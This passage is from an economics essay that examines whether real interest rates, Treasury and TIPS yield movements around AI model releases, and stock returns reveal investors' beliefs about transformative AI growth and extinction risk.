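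### Evidence on growth and on the risk of death

Economists have long struggled to test the link between growth and interest rates because real rates are hard to measure. Most older studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation and subtracted it from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country had them. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary 10-year yields. They also used the price of insurance against government default to estimate and remove default risk.

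In the inflation-linked sample, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the wider sample, the figure was only about 0.2. The economists trust comparisons of changes over time more, and in those a one-point rise in expected growth went with an average rise of about half a point in the real rate. In the simplest version of the theory, that slope is γ. With a slope of one half, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add roughly 15 points to interest rates, which is half the increase in the textbook example but still large enough to be obvious.

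The fit is loose, though, with changes in expected growth accounting for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues also left out cases where expected growth had moved by more than half a percentage point between two surveys, because they suspected noise. They report that the signs stay the same when these cases are included. The estimates therefore describe how rates respond to small revisions in the outlook, and applying them to a 28-percentage-point jump requires some trust in the theory.

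They also compared real interest rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks on a chart because the ten-year periods overlap, the four economies tend to rise and fall together, and inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades.

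Extinction has no comparable history, so the evidence comes from studies of people who learned something about their own lifespan. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on schooling. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to invest less when they expect to die sooner. But these studies don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone's prospects worsen at once, because an individual's death leaves the rest of the economy intact.

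The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war, but the original forum post and the academic version conflict on how that fear is related to saving. The forum post cites papers in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. According to the academic version, most of these studies link greater fear with higher saving, though a comparison of 19 rich countries found the opposite. Even a clear result wouldn't settle much about extinction, because nuclear war would leave survivors.

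### Low rates in 2022, higher rates now

In the forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates were low. The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% a year, so a buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the purchasing power she put in. Investors who expected a utopia or an apocalypse within 50 years would hardly have accepted those terms.

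The post concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit by betting on higher rates. The three economists estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone. They were most confident about the near term, and wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

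Real rates have risen a lot since then. The yield on 10-year TIPS, the US Treasury's inflation-linked bonds, was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives a 30-year TIPS yield of 3.19% on November 23, about twice the rate at the end of 2022. The Treasury's November 19 auction of 10-year TIPS produced the highest real yield at such an auction since July 2002.

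In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin called the 30-year rate, then 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said it was nothing like what he would expect if investors shared the beliefs common in San Francisco. But his claim is narrower than the 2023 conclusion. He said that rates are evidence against explosive growth in the next five, ten or perhaps 20 years, but that it would be hard to detect whether investors expected 5% growth, a rate he would consider astounding.

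A rough calculation from the 2023 post shows why. Using their historical comparison of rates and growth, the three economists translated America's 10-year rate of 1.6% into expected growth of 2.6% a year, and Britain's −0.2% into 0.7%. They warned that this took the data far too seriously. On a straight line through those two points, the current rate of 2.91% would correspond to growth of about 4% a year for a decade, roughly the pace America reached in the late 1990s. If taken as a forecast, that would be remarkable, but still far below 30%.

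Commentators mostly explain the rise without AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year yields since late February had come from real rates. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), another article on the German site, attributes the high real yields to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, which was 3.8% in October. This explanation fits short-term rates better than very long ones. Together, the 10-year and 30-year yields on November 23 imply a real rate of about 3.4% between 2036 and 2056, long after the current round of rate increases should have ended. Part of that 3.4% is a term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for decades, so the figure is not purely a forecast of future rates.

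AI may also be raising interest rates by increasing demand for capital. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this has probably pushed up rates already. Yields would rise in this way even if lenders expected AI to be an ordinary, profitable technology rather than a cause of utopia or extinction.

### How much extinction risk would show up in a yield

The hazard rate enters the equation directly, so the survey answers can be converted into the effect they would have on interest rates if investors believed them. The median expert's estimate of 5% by 2050 under rapid progress, treated as a probability of extinction, implies a hazard of about 0.2% a year. The AI safety leaders' estimate of 25% by 2100 implies 0.4% a year if the risk is spread evenly, but 2.9% a year if it all falls within the next ten years.

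| Investors' belief about extinction | Hazard per year | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by 2050 | 0.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% by 2100, spread evenly | 0.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% within ten years, none afterwards | 2.9% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |

The first two effects would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields, so nobody could detect the change if every bondholder adopted the median expert's view. The real yield at 10-year TIPS auctions rose by more than one percentage point in a year, from 1.843% in November 2025, as reported in Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025), to 2.903% a year later. Even within the first half of 2026, the 10-year real yield ranged from 1.72% to 2.21%, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026).

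Only the third belief would stand out. It would add 2.9 points to today's 10-year yield, bringing it to about 5.8%, well above the record of 4.41% that *US-Anleihen* gives for January 2000. It would also push the 10-year yield above the 30-year yield, which is currently higher, because the 30-year yield averages the dangerous decade with two safe ones. But the size of a rise alone wouldn't identify its cause. The 10-year real rate rose almost as much in 2022, from below −1% in March to 1.6% in December, while central banks were raising rates to bring down inflation.

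An analyst cannot use the level of interest rates to confirm or rule out a one-in-five chance of extinction, because the estimate depends too heavily on γ. The 30-year yield is 3.19%. If impatience is 1%, expected growth is 1.5% and γ is 1, then subtracting impatience and γ times growth from the yield leaves about 0.7% a year, ignoring uncertainty. Treated as extinction risk, that amounts to a 19% chance of extinction within 30 years. If γ is 1.5, an equally respectable value, nothing is left over. Economists disagree about γ by far more than half a point.

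### A boom and an extinction have almost the same effect

Chow and colleagues regard it as a strength that the prospect of either growth or extinction raises interest rates. In an appendix to their post, they argue that share prices have no such clear direction, because a boom might raise them and extinction would wipe them out. One commenter on the post was unconvinced that real rates were any more reliable than the shares of chip companies. Having both prospects push rates the same way is useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, but it is a serious drawback for estimating the risk of catastrophe, since a high rate could mean that investors expect extinction or rapid growth.

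Rapid growth and extinction are harder to tell apart than the equation suggests, because a bond's payout would be worth little to investors after a boom and nothing after extinction. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that consumption will grow by 30% a year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 1% growth. After ten years of such a boom, people would be almost 14 times as rich, so with γ at 1, a dollar would be worth about 7% of what it is worth to them now. With impatience at 1%, the possibility of a boom raises the 10-year rate from 2% to about 3.0%. A 10% chance of extinction over the decade would instead raise it to about 3.1%.

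Interest rates are a much weaker measure of investors' expectations about AI when those expectations are uncertain. In the same example, a certain boom would lift the interest rate to 31%, but a one-in-ten chance of that boom would add only one percentage point, because the bond keeps its full value in the other nine cases. The forum post's claim that uncertainty about AI leaves the core logic unchanged is true of the direction of the effect, but not its size. Low rates in 2022 were therefore good evidence that investors did not firmly expect transformative AI within ten years, but much weaker evidence that they gave it less than a 10% chance.

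### Catastrophes with survivors

The table's figure of 0.2 points overstates the effect of the panel's 5%, because most people would survive an AI catastrophe as the survey defines it. If a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity and left everyone else's consumption unchanged, the average lender's risk of death would be a tenth of what it would be if everyone died, and the effect on interest rates would be about 0.02 points.

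A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would surely also make the survivors poorer, which would push interest rates down instead. If it cut their consumption as much as Chen's AI shock cuts the typical household's, an extra dollar would be worth about 3.2 times as much to them. Investors who feared this would want the protection of safe bonds and would accept lower interest to get it. With the same 5% chance by 2050, the real rate would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. A lower interest rate could therefore mean that investors had become more worried about AI.

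Chow and colleagues accept this point in their post, writing that disasters that spare humanity don't necessarily raise real rates and are thought to lower them. They therefore restrict their claim to true extinction, which is consistent but makes their measure of little use for assessing the catastrophes the panel was asked about.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates. With γ at 2, raising the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2% to 10% would lower the interest rate by 2.9 percentage points, enough to offset the whole effect of a 25% chance of extinction within ten years. Nobody knows whether AI has made investors that uncertain. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the asset manager PIMCO says AI could reduce real rates over the medium term, partly through precautionary saving and partly because faster growth would improve the government's finances.

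### Who receives the growth

The equation treats society as one person, so it leaves out the possibility that AI enriches the people who own it while other people lose their wages. The economist Caleb Maresca has written two models of this possibility, and they reach opposite conclusions.

The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that AI will take over human work and that each household's share of the AI labour will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. Money that is lent out can't be used to buy capital, so lenders demand more interest, and borrowers who want to get ahead will pay it. In the paper's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households also accept a poor return on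 the capital itself, because owning it will give them a larger share of the AI labour.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract describing Maresca's second model. In the model, annual growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, as one would expect if people who stood to lose their wages rushed to buy safe bonds. The equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%, so the gains from AI are available to those who hold risky capital. Yields of every maturity fall slightly, even when Maresca assumes that firms adopt AI very fast. He concludes that economists should be cautious about reading long-term yields as a signal of what markets expect.

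In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek gets a high interest rate from a simpler model, an economy of machines that produce more machines. The natural interest rate equals the machines' growth rate minus the rate at which they wear out. If the stock of machines could grow by 20% a year and 5% wore out, nobody would lend at less than 15%. This conflicts with Maresca's second model less than it seems to, because capital earns a very high return in both. The models differ on whether a safe bond has to match that return.

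The forum post anticipated part of this criticism. It argues that asset prices reflect investors' beliefs roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save would push up interest rates. It adds that an economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The first argument works only if the elite are sure they will be among the winners. A wealthy investor who thinks she might be among the losers has the same reason to buy safe bonds as anyone else. The second argument is stronger, but it does not address growth of 11%, which would still be faster than any America has seen in modern times.

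Growth might also fail to make people feel richer in the way the theory requires. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues concede that if new goods keep appearing, an extra dollar can stay valuable however much people consume. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy medical treatment that adds forty years of healthy life has good reason to save for it. People who care only about how they compare with their neighbours also have no reason to save less during a boom that lifts everyone equally. In both cases, only the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates.

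### Whether people spend more when they fear the end

Some readers of the original argument doubt that fear of extinction would make people save less. An investor could reason that her savings matter only if humanity survives, so she might as well plan for survival. Similarly, a card player with a losing hand plays as though the one card that can rescue him is coming, because otherwise his choice makes no difference.

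This is a good argument against spending all of one's savings, but under the equation, the interest rate rises even if investors shift their plans only a little toward the present. An investor who sees a 25% chance of extinction has a reason to make that shift, because she sees only a 75% chance of being able to use what she saves, while she can enjoy what she spends today for certain.

People who fear extinction may also have little influence on bond prices. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised to make decades from now. A fund manager who expects human extinction still has to meet those promises and can't spend the pensioners' money early.

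Chow and colleagues argue that forward-looking traders are enough to move prices, even if ordinary households don't look far ahead. That seems right for a coming boom, since a trader who foresees it can expect to profit. But no trader could collect after extinction, so one who foresees it can profit only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to sell to them. She therefore has to predict their fears as well as the event.

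### Whether AI has moved the natural rate

Models disagree about the direction of the effect, so the best remaining test is how interest rates have moved as news about AI came in. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) attempt this for the natural rate of interest (r\*), the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. The distinction between natural and actual rates matters because a central bank fighting inflation can push actual rates well above the natural rate for years, even if nobody's expectations of long-run growth have changed.

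Estimates of the natural rate of interest fell for decades and have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will want more capital and households that anticipate higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, thinks AI will hold down prices by expanding what the economy can produce, which would allow lower rates.

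Christensen and Rudebusch used four models to estimate the natural rate daily from TIPS prices, after removing the term premium and, in some models, an allowance for how hard the bonds are to trade. The estimates rose by about 1.2 percentage points on average from their lows in 2020 and 2021. But each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around 26 dates when leading AI companies released major models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to September 2025. If AI were behind the increase, much of it should have come in those windows.

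News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from the Fed's meetings accounted for none of it. The two economists call the increase a puzzle. The timing also makes AI less likely to be the main cause, since most of the rise took place between 2021 and 2023 and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022.

The declines around AI releases fit other research on bond yields, but the statistical evidence is modest. Three of the four estimates are statistically significant by a lenient standard, but only one by the usual standard. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that investors may learn about AI gradually, from company earnings calls, rumours and their own use of it, in which case changes around release dates would miss much of the effect. They also don't establish why rates fell. Possible explanations include precautionary saving, Warsh's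 view of prices, and a belief that AI will raise tax revenue and make government debt safer.

None of these explanations involves investors becoming less afraid of extinction, though the equation would also allow that. A new model that behaved better than expected could in principle lower both h and the interest rate. The study's data end in September 2025, before the further one-point rise in 10-year real yields.

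## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The natural-rate estimates that Christensen and Rudebusch studied dipped a little around AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi looked for the same pattern in bond yields over longer windows and found much larger falls. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on some US government bonds fell by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) around these dates and were still lower six weeks later.

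In theory, fear of extinction raises yields, so a fall could mean that investors became less afraid of it with each new model. It could also mean, among other things, that they became more afraid of a catastrophe that most people would survive.

### Thirty releases in three years

Andrews and Farboodi picked the four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They studied government bonds because their payments don't depend on AI companies' profits. So a change in the price of a safe bond probably comes from a change in M, the value investors put on having money in the future.

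The releases came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and a single trading day could be five days after one release and ten days before another. The two economists therefore used a regression that estimates the average change in yield for each day before or after a release, such as the third day after. They then added up these changes to get the total movement over the 15 or 30 trading days on either side of a release. This method handles the overlap properly only if every release has roughly the same effect and the effects simply add together.

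### Whether chance could explain the falls

Yields move all the time, so the economists checked how often a fall this large would occur around dates unrelated to AI. In their permutation test, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. The p-value is the share of random sets that produce a movement at least as extreme as the real one, so a low p-value makes chance a poor explanation. A p-value of 0.05 means that, if releases had no effect, a movement at least this extreme would occur about one time in 20.

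The permutation test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, which may be wrong if one company hurries out a model after a rival's launch. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which preserves any clustering of releases. But it requires many months of data after the last release, so the economists had to drop every release after July 7, 2025, leaving 22 of the 30 dates.

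Andrews and Farboodi also looked at many bonds, of different maturities and both with and without inflation protection, so one might show a large fall by chance. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme movement among all the bonds with the most extreme movement in each random or shifted version. The table gives the corrected p-values, including those for two groups of releases that they also examined separately.

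| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 followed by earlier forecasts for general AI | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 followed by later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, the 15-day result remains statistically significant after the correction, though only at the lenient 10% level under the time-shift test. The 30-day results do not remain significant. This doesn't show that the effect fades, because longer windows take in more unrelated news, but it does weaken the evidence.

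The correction accounts for the number of bonds but not the choice of window. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value gives a single result for both windows. Across all 30 releases, that result is 0.078 under the permutation test and 0.16 under the time-shift test, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is therefore suggestive at best. It is stronger for the 17 releases that seemed to bring general AI closer.

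### Faster and slower progress

The economists classified each release using a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will be announced. The system must pass for human in a demanding test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The economists counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast date moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later.

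Yields fell significantly only around the 17 good-news releases. After the correction, the fall remains significant in both windows under the permutation test and in the shorter window under the time-shift test. The permutation p-value is 0.028 even after multiplying it by four to account for the two windows and two groups.

The second group is small, so a significant fall in the first group and an insignificant one in the second don't prove that the groups differ. A better test is whether yields fell more when the forecast moved further. They did in the 15-day windows, where the rank correlation between the change in the 10-year TIPS yield and the change in the forecast date was 0.61 (1 is a perfect match). In the 30-day windows, the correlation was weak and insignificant.

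The rank correlation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the releases as separate events. OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within a week of one another in November 2025. Their windows cover nearly the same days, so the changes in yield and in the forecast are nearly the same for all three, and the test in effect counts one observation three times.

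Yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the others. Almost all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, however. By late 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise, so it can't explain much about the 16 releases in 2025.

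### Could falling extinction risk explain it?

One test divides the price of ordinary Treasury bonds by the price of TIPS that mature on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone would leave this ratio unchanged. Around the AI releases, the ratio rose for bonds with at least nine years to maturity, so something other than extinction risk must have changed too. The most obvious candidate is a fall in expected inflation, which would make an ordinary bond's fixed payments worth more.

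This rules out extinction risk as the only cause, but it could still be one of several. The economist Daniel Björkegren (2026) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields on ordinary 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around a similar set of releases, while yields on 30-year TIPS fell by 7 to 10. Extinction risk can't explain the difference, which is a little under half of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but it could in principle explain the fall in TIPS yields.

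To see how large a change in beliefs that would take, Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the interest-rate equation for loans that begin in ten years' time. In the notation used for the earlier equation, and leaving out influences unrelated to AI, it is

f = δ + h + γg − ½γ²nσ²

Here f is the yearly real rate that investors can lock in today for a loan that starts in ten years and lasts n years. The other symbols are as before, except that h now covers any extreme outcome that makes money useless, and g and σ² are now the long-run growth rate and investors' uncertainty about it.

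The last term grows with n because a mistake about a permanent growth rate compounds every year. If AI releases made investors less sure about growth, rates on longer loans would therefore fall more than rates on shorter ones. The economists compared the weeks around releases with ordinary periods and found almost no such pattern. Rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points for loans of every length. In the model, this means the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, lowered expected growth by 0.049 points (with γ at 2), or did some of each.

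The first of these readings is very hard to believe. The survey experts' forecast for rapid AI progress implies a risk of about 0.2% a year, so two average releases would remove nearly all of it and a third would take it below zero. The falls over 30 releases add up to 2.93 percentage points, so investors would have had to start in November 2022 with a yearly hazard of at least 2.93%, or about a one-in-four chance of an extreme outcome every decade. That is about seven times the rate implied by the AI safety leaders' answers if their risk is spread evenly over the century.

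Such a hazard is also hard to reconcile with real rates of about 1.6% at the end of 2022, because it alone would have added more than 1.6 percentage points. Only very strong demand for precautionary saving could have brought rates down that far.

Falling extinction risk could still explain a small part of the movement. If it accounted for a tenth of the fall, or about one basis point per release, the total would be 0.3 percentage points, much closer to the scale of the experts' forecasts. But nobody could detect a one-basis-point movement in these data.

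"Extreme outcome" also includes a world of unlimited abundance, so the same fall in yields could mean that investors thought abundance had become less likely. Bond yields can't distinguish this from less fear of catastrophe, because both enter the equation through h.

Both interpretations are hard to reconcile with the direction of the news. Yields fell when general AI seemed to be coming sooner. The experts surveyed in 2026 consider a catastrophe much more likely if progress is rapid, so if investors agreed, news of faster progress should have made them more afraid and raised yields. It is even harder to see why faster progress would make abundance less likely.

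An investor could still find a powerful new model reassuring if it behaved well. Each harmless release might slightly reduce her fear, and a single alarming one might bring most of it back. Yields would then often fall a little and occasionally rise a lot. This explanation is coherent, but a question about when AI will pass certain tests doesn't measure how safe investors think AI is.

#### More fear of a catastrophe with survivors

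Yields might also have fallen because investors became more afraid of an AI catastrophe that leaves most people alive. With the loss of consumption that Chen assumes, yields would fall by the average of 0.098 points if investors raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe by roughly 0.05 percentage points.

The test for uncertainty about growth doesn't rule out the explanation that yields fell because investors saw a greater risk of disaster. The test is for whether rates fall more on longer loans, but a constant yearly risk of disaster lowers all distant rates by the same amount, which is what the economists observed. This explanation is at least consistent with the news, since faster AI progress would mean more danger.

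It also becomes implausible when added up over many releases, because thirty of them would raise the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points, well over ten times what the experts' overall forecasts imply. For a single release, though, the same fall in yields could mean investors saw either less risk of extinction or more risk of a catastrophe with survivors. An analyst can't tell which without other evidence.

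### Savings, wealth and public finances

If yields fell because investors expected slower growth, 30 releases would have lowered expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, from a normal rate of 2% to about 0.5%. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss other explanations in which investors can be optimistic about AI while yields fall. Maresca's second model is one such explanation, in which people who expect AI to threaten their wages want safe bonds even if the economy as a whole does well.

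Another possibility is a savings glut. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of their income as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, its interest rate is

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 0.5 to 1, the interest rate falls from 2.7% to 2%. Good news about AI could therefore lower the rates that investors expect in the distant future simply because rich people will have more money to lend.

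The timing in Caballero's account fits the bond data poorly. In the revised version of his paper, he finds that interest rates rise during the boom, while firms compete for money to invest, and are lower only after the economy has built up its stock of AI capital. But TIPS yields fell around the good-news releases at every maturity Andrews and Farboodi examined, and fell most at the shortest ones. A boom that raises rates for several years should have pushed those short yields up.

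The third explanation concerns taxes. The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that anyone who owns Treasury bonds is already betting on growth. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion.

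They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the government's $32 trillion of debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully took this into account, although the same essay elsewhere gives 101. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around the 17 releases. Using either the 70 or the 101 estimate, investors would need to have raised their growth forecasts by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per release to produce that fall. The explanation's great advantage is that investors could plausibly have changed their forecasts by that much.

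An expected improvement in government finances would also explain why ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, because a government with healthier finances has less reason to let inflation erode its debts. The Two Cents attributes 39 of the 101 basis points to lower expected inflation. PIMCO found further support in its own study of AI releases. About half of the fall in long-term yields in that study came from a lower term premium, as one would expect if investors worried less about the government's debts.

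If Treasury yields fell because investors thought US government debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in it around the releases. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell around the good-news releases, by slightly more than Treasury yields did. If only the government's finances had improved, company bond yields should have fallen less than Treasury yields. But AI could also have made companies safer, so the comparison doesn't settle whether investors saw government debt as safer.

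Congress could also use the extra revenue to cut taxes. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years, and bondholders who remember this might not expect to benefit much from an AI boom.

Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation of the falls in yields. In *Bond market signals blur AI's optimistic narrative* (2025), they wrote that investors were unconvinced that AI would bring lasting growth, let alone an extreme outcome. By July 2026, with more releases and several competing explanations to consider, they concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Yields fell in both versions of the study, so the falls alone can't show whether investors are hopeful or sceptical about AI.

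### Open and closed models

Most of the models in these studies are closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model to itself and sells access to it. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren added open-weight releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 24 closed and 23 open.

Yields on ordinary 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The evidence for the rise is weaker, and Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the general trend in yields in some of his checks. The difference between closed and open releases was more robust. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

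This removes the need to assume that investors lost a huge fear of extinction over three years. But the technology in open and closed models is much the same, so fear of catastrophe can explain the difference in yields only if investors believe very strongly that open models are more dangerous. Some AI researchers do consider them more dangerous, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't take them back. Yields on 30-year TIPS rose by 7 to 9 basis points around the average open release, so each release would have had to add 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points to investors' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction. Bond traders seem very unlikely to have reacted that way to a model that was usually weaker than the best closed ones.

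A less dramatic explanation is that open models increase investment. Many kinds of firm can build on these models and may borrow to buy computers and adapt them, which would push up interest rates. Björkegren considers this and several other explanations, including that the two kinds of release happened to coincide with different market news, but does not choose between them.

In his larger sample, he also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast date earlier and those that moved it later, which casts doubt on the split by forecasts. When Andrews and Farboodi expanded their own list to 44 dates by adding Meta's and DeepSeek's releases, they still found that yields fell around the good-news group, though the fall was less significant. With so few events, small changes in the list of releases affect which pattern looks important.

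### Other news and early movement

With only 30 dates, a few unusual weeks could account for the whole result. OpenAI released GPT-4, and Anthropic its first Claude model, on March 14, 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors rushing into safe bonds. The results were similar when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single date. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the falls were no longer significant for some combinations of dates.

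They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and tried drawing their random dates only from days with a Federal Reserve meeting, an inflation report, a Treasury auction or some other scheduled event. The falls in long-term yields around good-news releases remained significant in these checks. The falls are therefore unlikely to be a coincidence with one regular kind of market news, though a few unrelated shocks could still have affected the result.

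The timing is harder to explain, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release, so investors would have needed to learn about the models two or three weeks early. Some information does leak. The evaluation group METR had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and other outsiders have tested models in advance. But according to Björkegren, Polymarket traders betting on GPT-5's release date began to raise their odds only about four days beforehand, although hints about the model's quality had been circulating for months. It would be surprising if bond traders had reacted much earlier than people betting on the release itself.

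Studies with narrower windows avoid some of the unrelated news. PIMCO looked only at the 43 release days since January 2023. It tracked the real interest rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting in five years. This rate fell by about one percentage point in total on those days, or 2.3 basis points per release. Over the whole period it rose by about one point, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days.

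News of AI companies' borrowing also came on days without a model release. Some commentators partly blamed this borrowing when long-term Treasury yields reached multiyear highs, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). A study of release dates would miss almost all of this effect, so AI as a whole could be pushing yields up even if they reliably fall when a new model comes out.

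The size of the fall also depends heavily on the length of the window. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate fell by about one basis point per release over three days. Andrews and Farboodi found falls of more than ten basis points over windows of six weeks or longer. The studies measure different interest rates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But unless investors learn about AI gradually, most of the movement in the long windows has a cause other than the releases.

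## Whether share prices reflect AI risk news and AI policy

A fall in bond yields can have several explanations, because a few yields reflect everything investors expect of the economy. The stock market has thousands of prices, which can be compared with one another. Chow and colleagues avoided shares because AI could push their prices either way, but comparing companies partly solves that problem. If investors expect new AI rules, for example, shares in the companies those rules would hurt should fall further than the rest.

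In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) uses such comparisons to test whether American shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk earn higher returns. The pricing rule implies that they should if they do badly when investors most need money.

### From newspaper articles to a measure of risk news

Shen started with 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI, such as "chatbot", and a word for risk, such as "threat". These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025. Shen then identified 18 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that often occur together. The model treats each article as a mixture of topics, for example 60% chipmakers and 40% politics. Shen reviewed 20 typical articles for each topic and kept the 14 topics for which at least five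 of those articles described a harm from AI.

The next step was to match the topics with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven broad domains. Shen used a language model to compare each topic's commonest words with the catalogue's definitions, and set weak matches to zero. Only four domains matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each of the four, the amount of news on a given day is

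F = Σ θ × p

where θ is the share of an article devoted to a topic, p is the topic's weight in the domain, and the sum runs over all topics and all of that day's articles.

Investors should react only to news they didn't expect, so Shen predicted each day's figure from the previous day's and kept the difference as the surprise. The last step estimates each share's sensitivity from its daily returns, usually over three months:

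return − safe rate = α + β × surprise + known influences + noise

The known influences include movements in the whole market. A share with a positive β tends to rise after there is more of that kind of news than expected.

### Whether sensitivity earns a return

In the first test, Shen sorted shares into five groups by β every month and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the most sensitive fifth, short-selling the least sensitive fifth and holding both positions for a month. The alpha is the part of this profit that the known influences can't explain. For misinformation it was 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or 6% to 7% a year, about as much as shares in general earn over safe assets. The other three domains produced no reliable profit.

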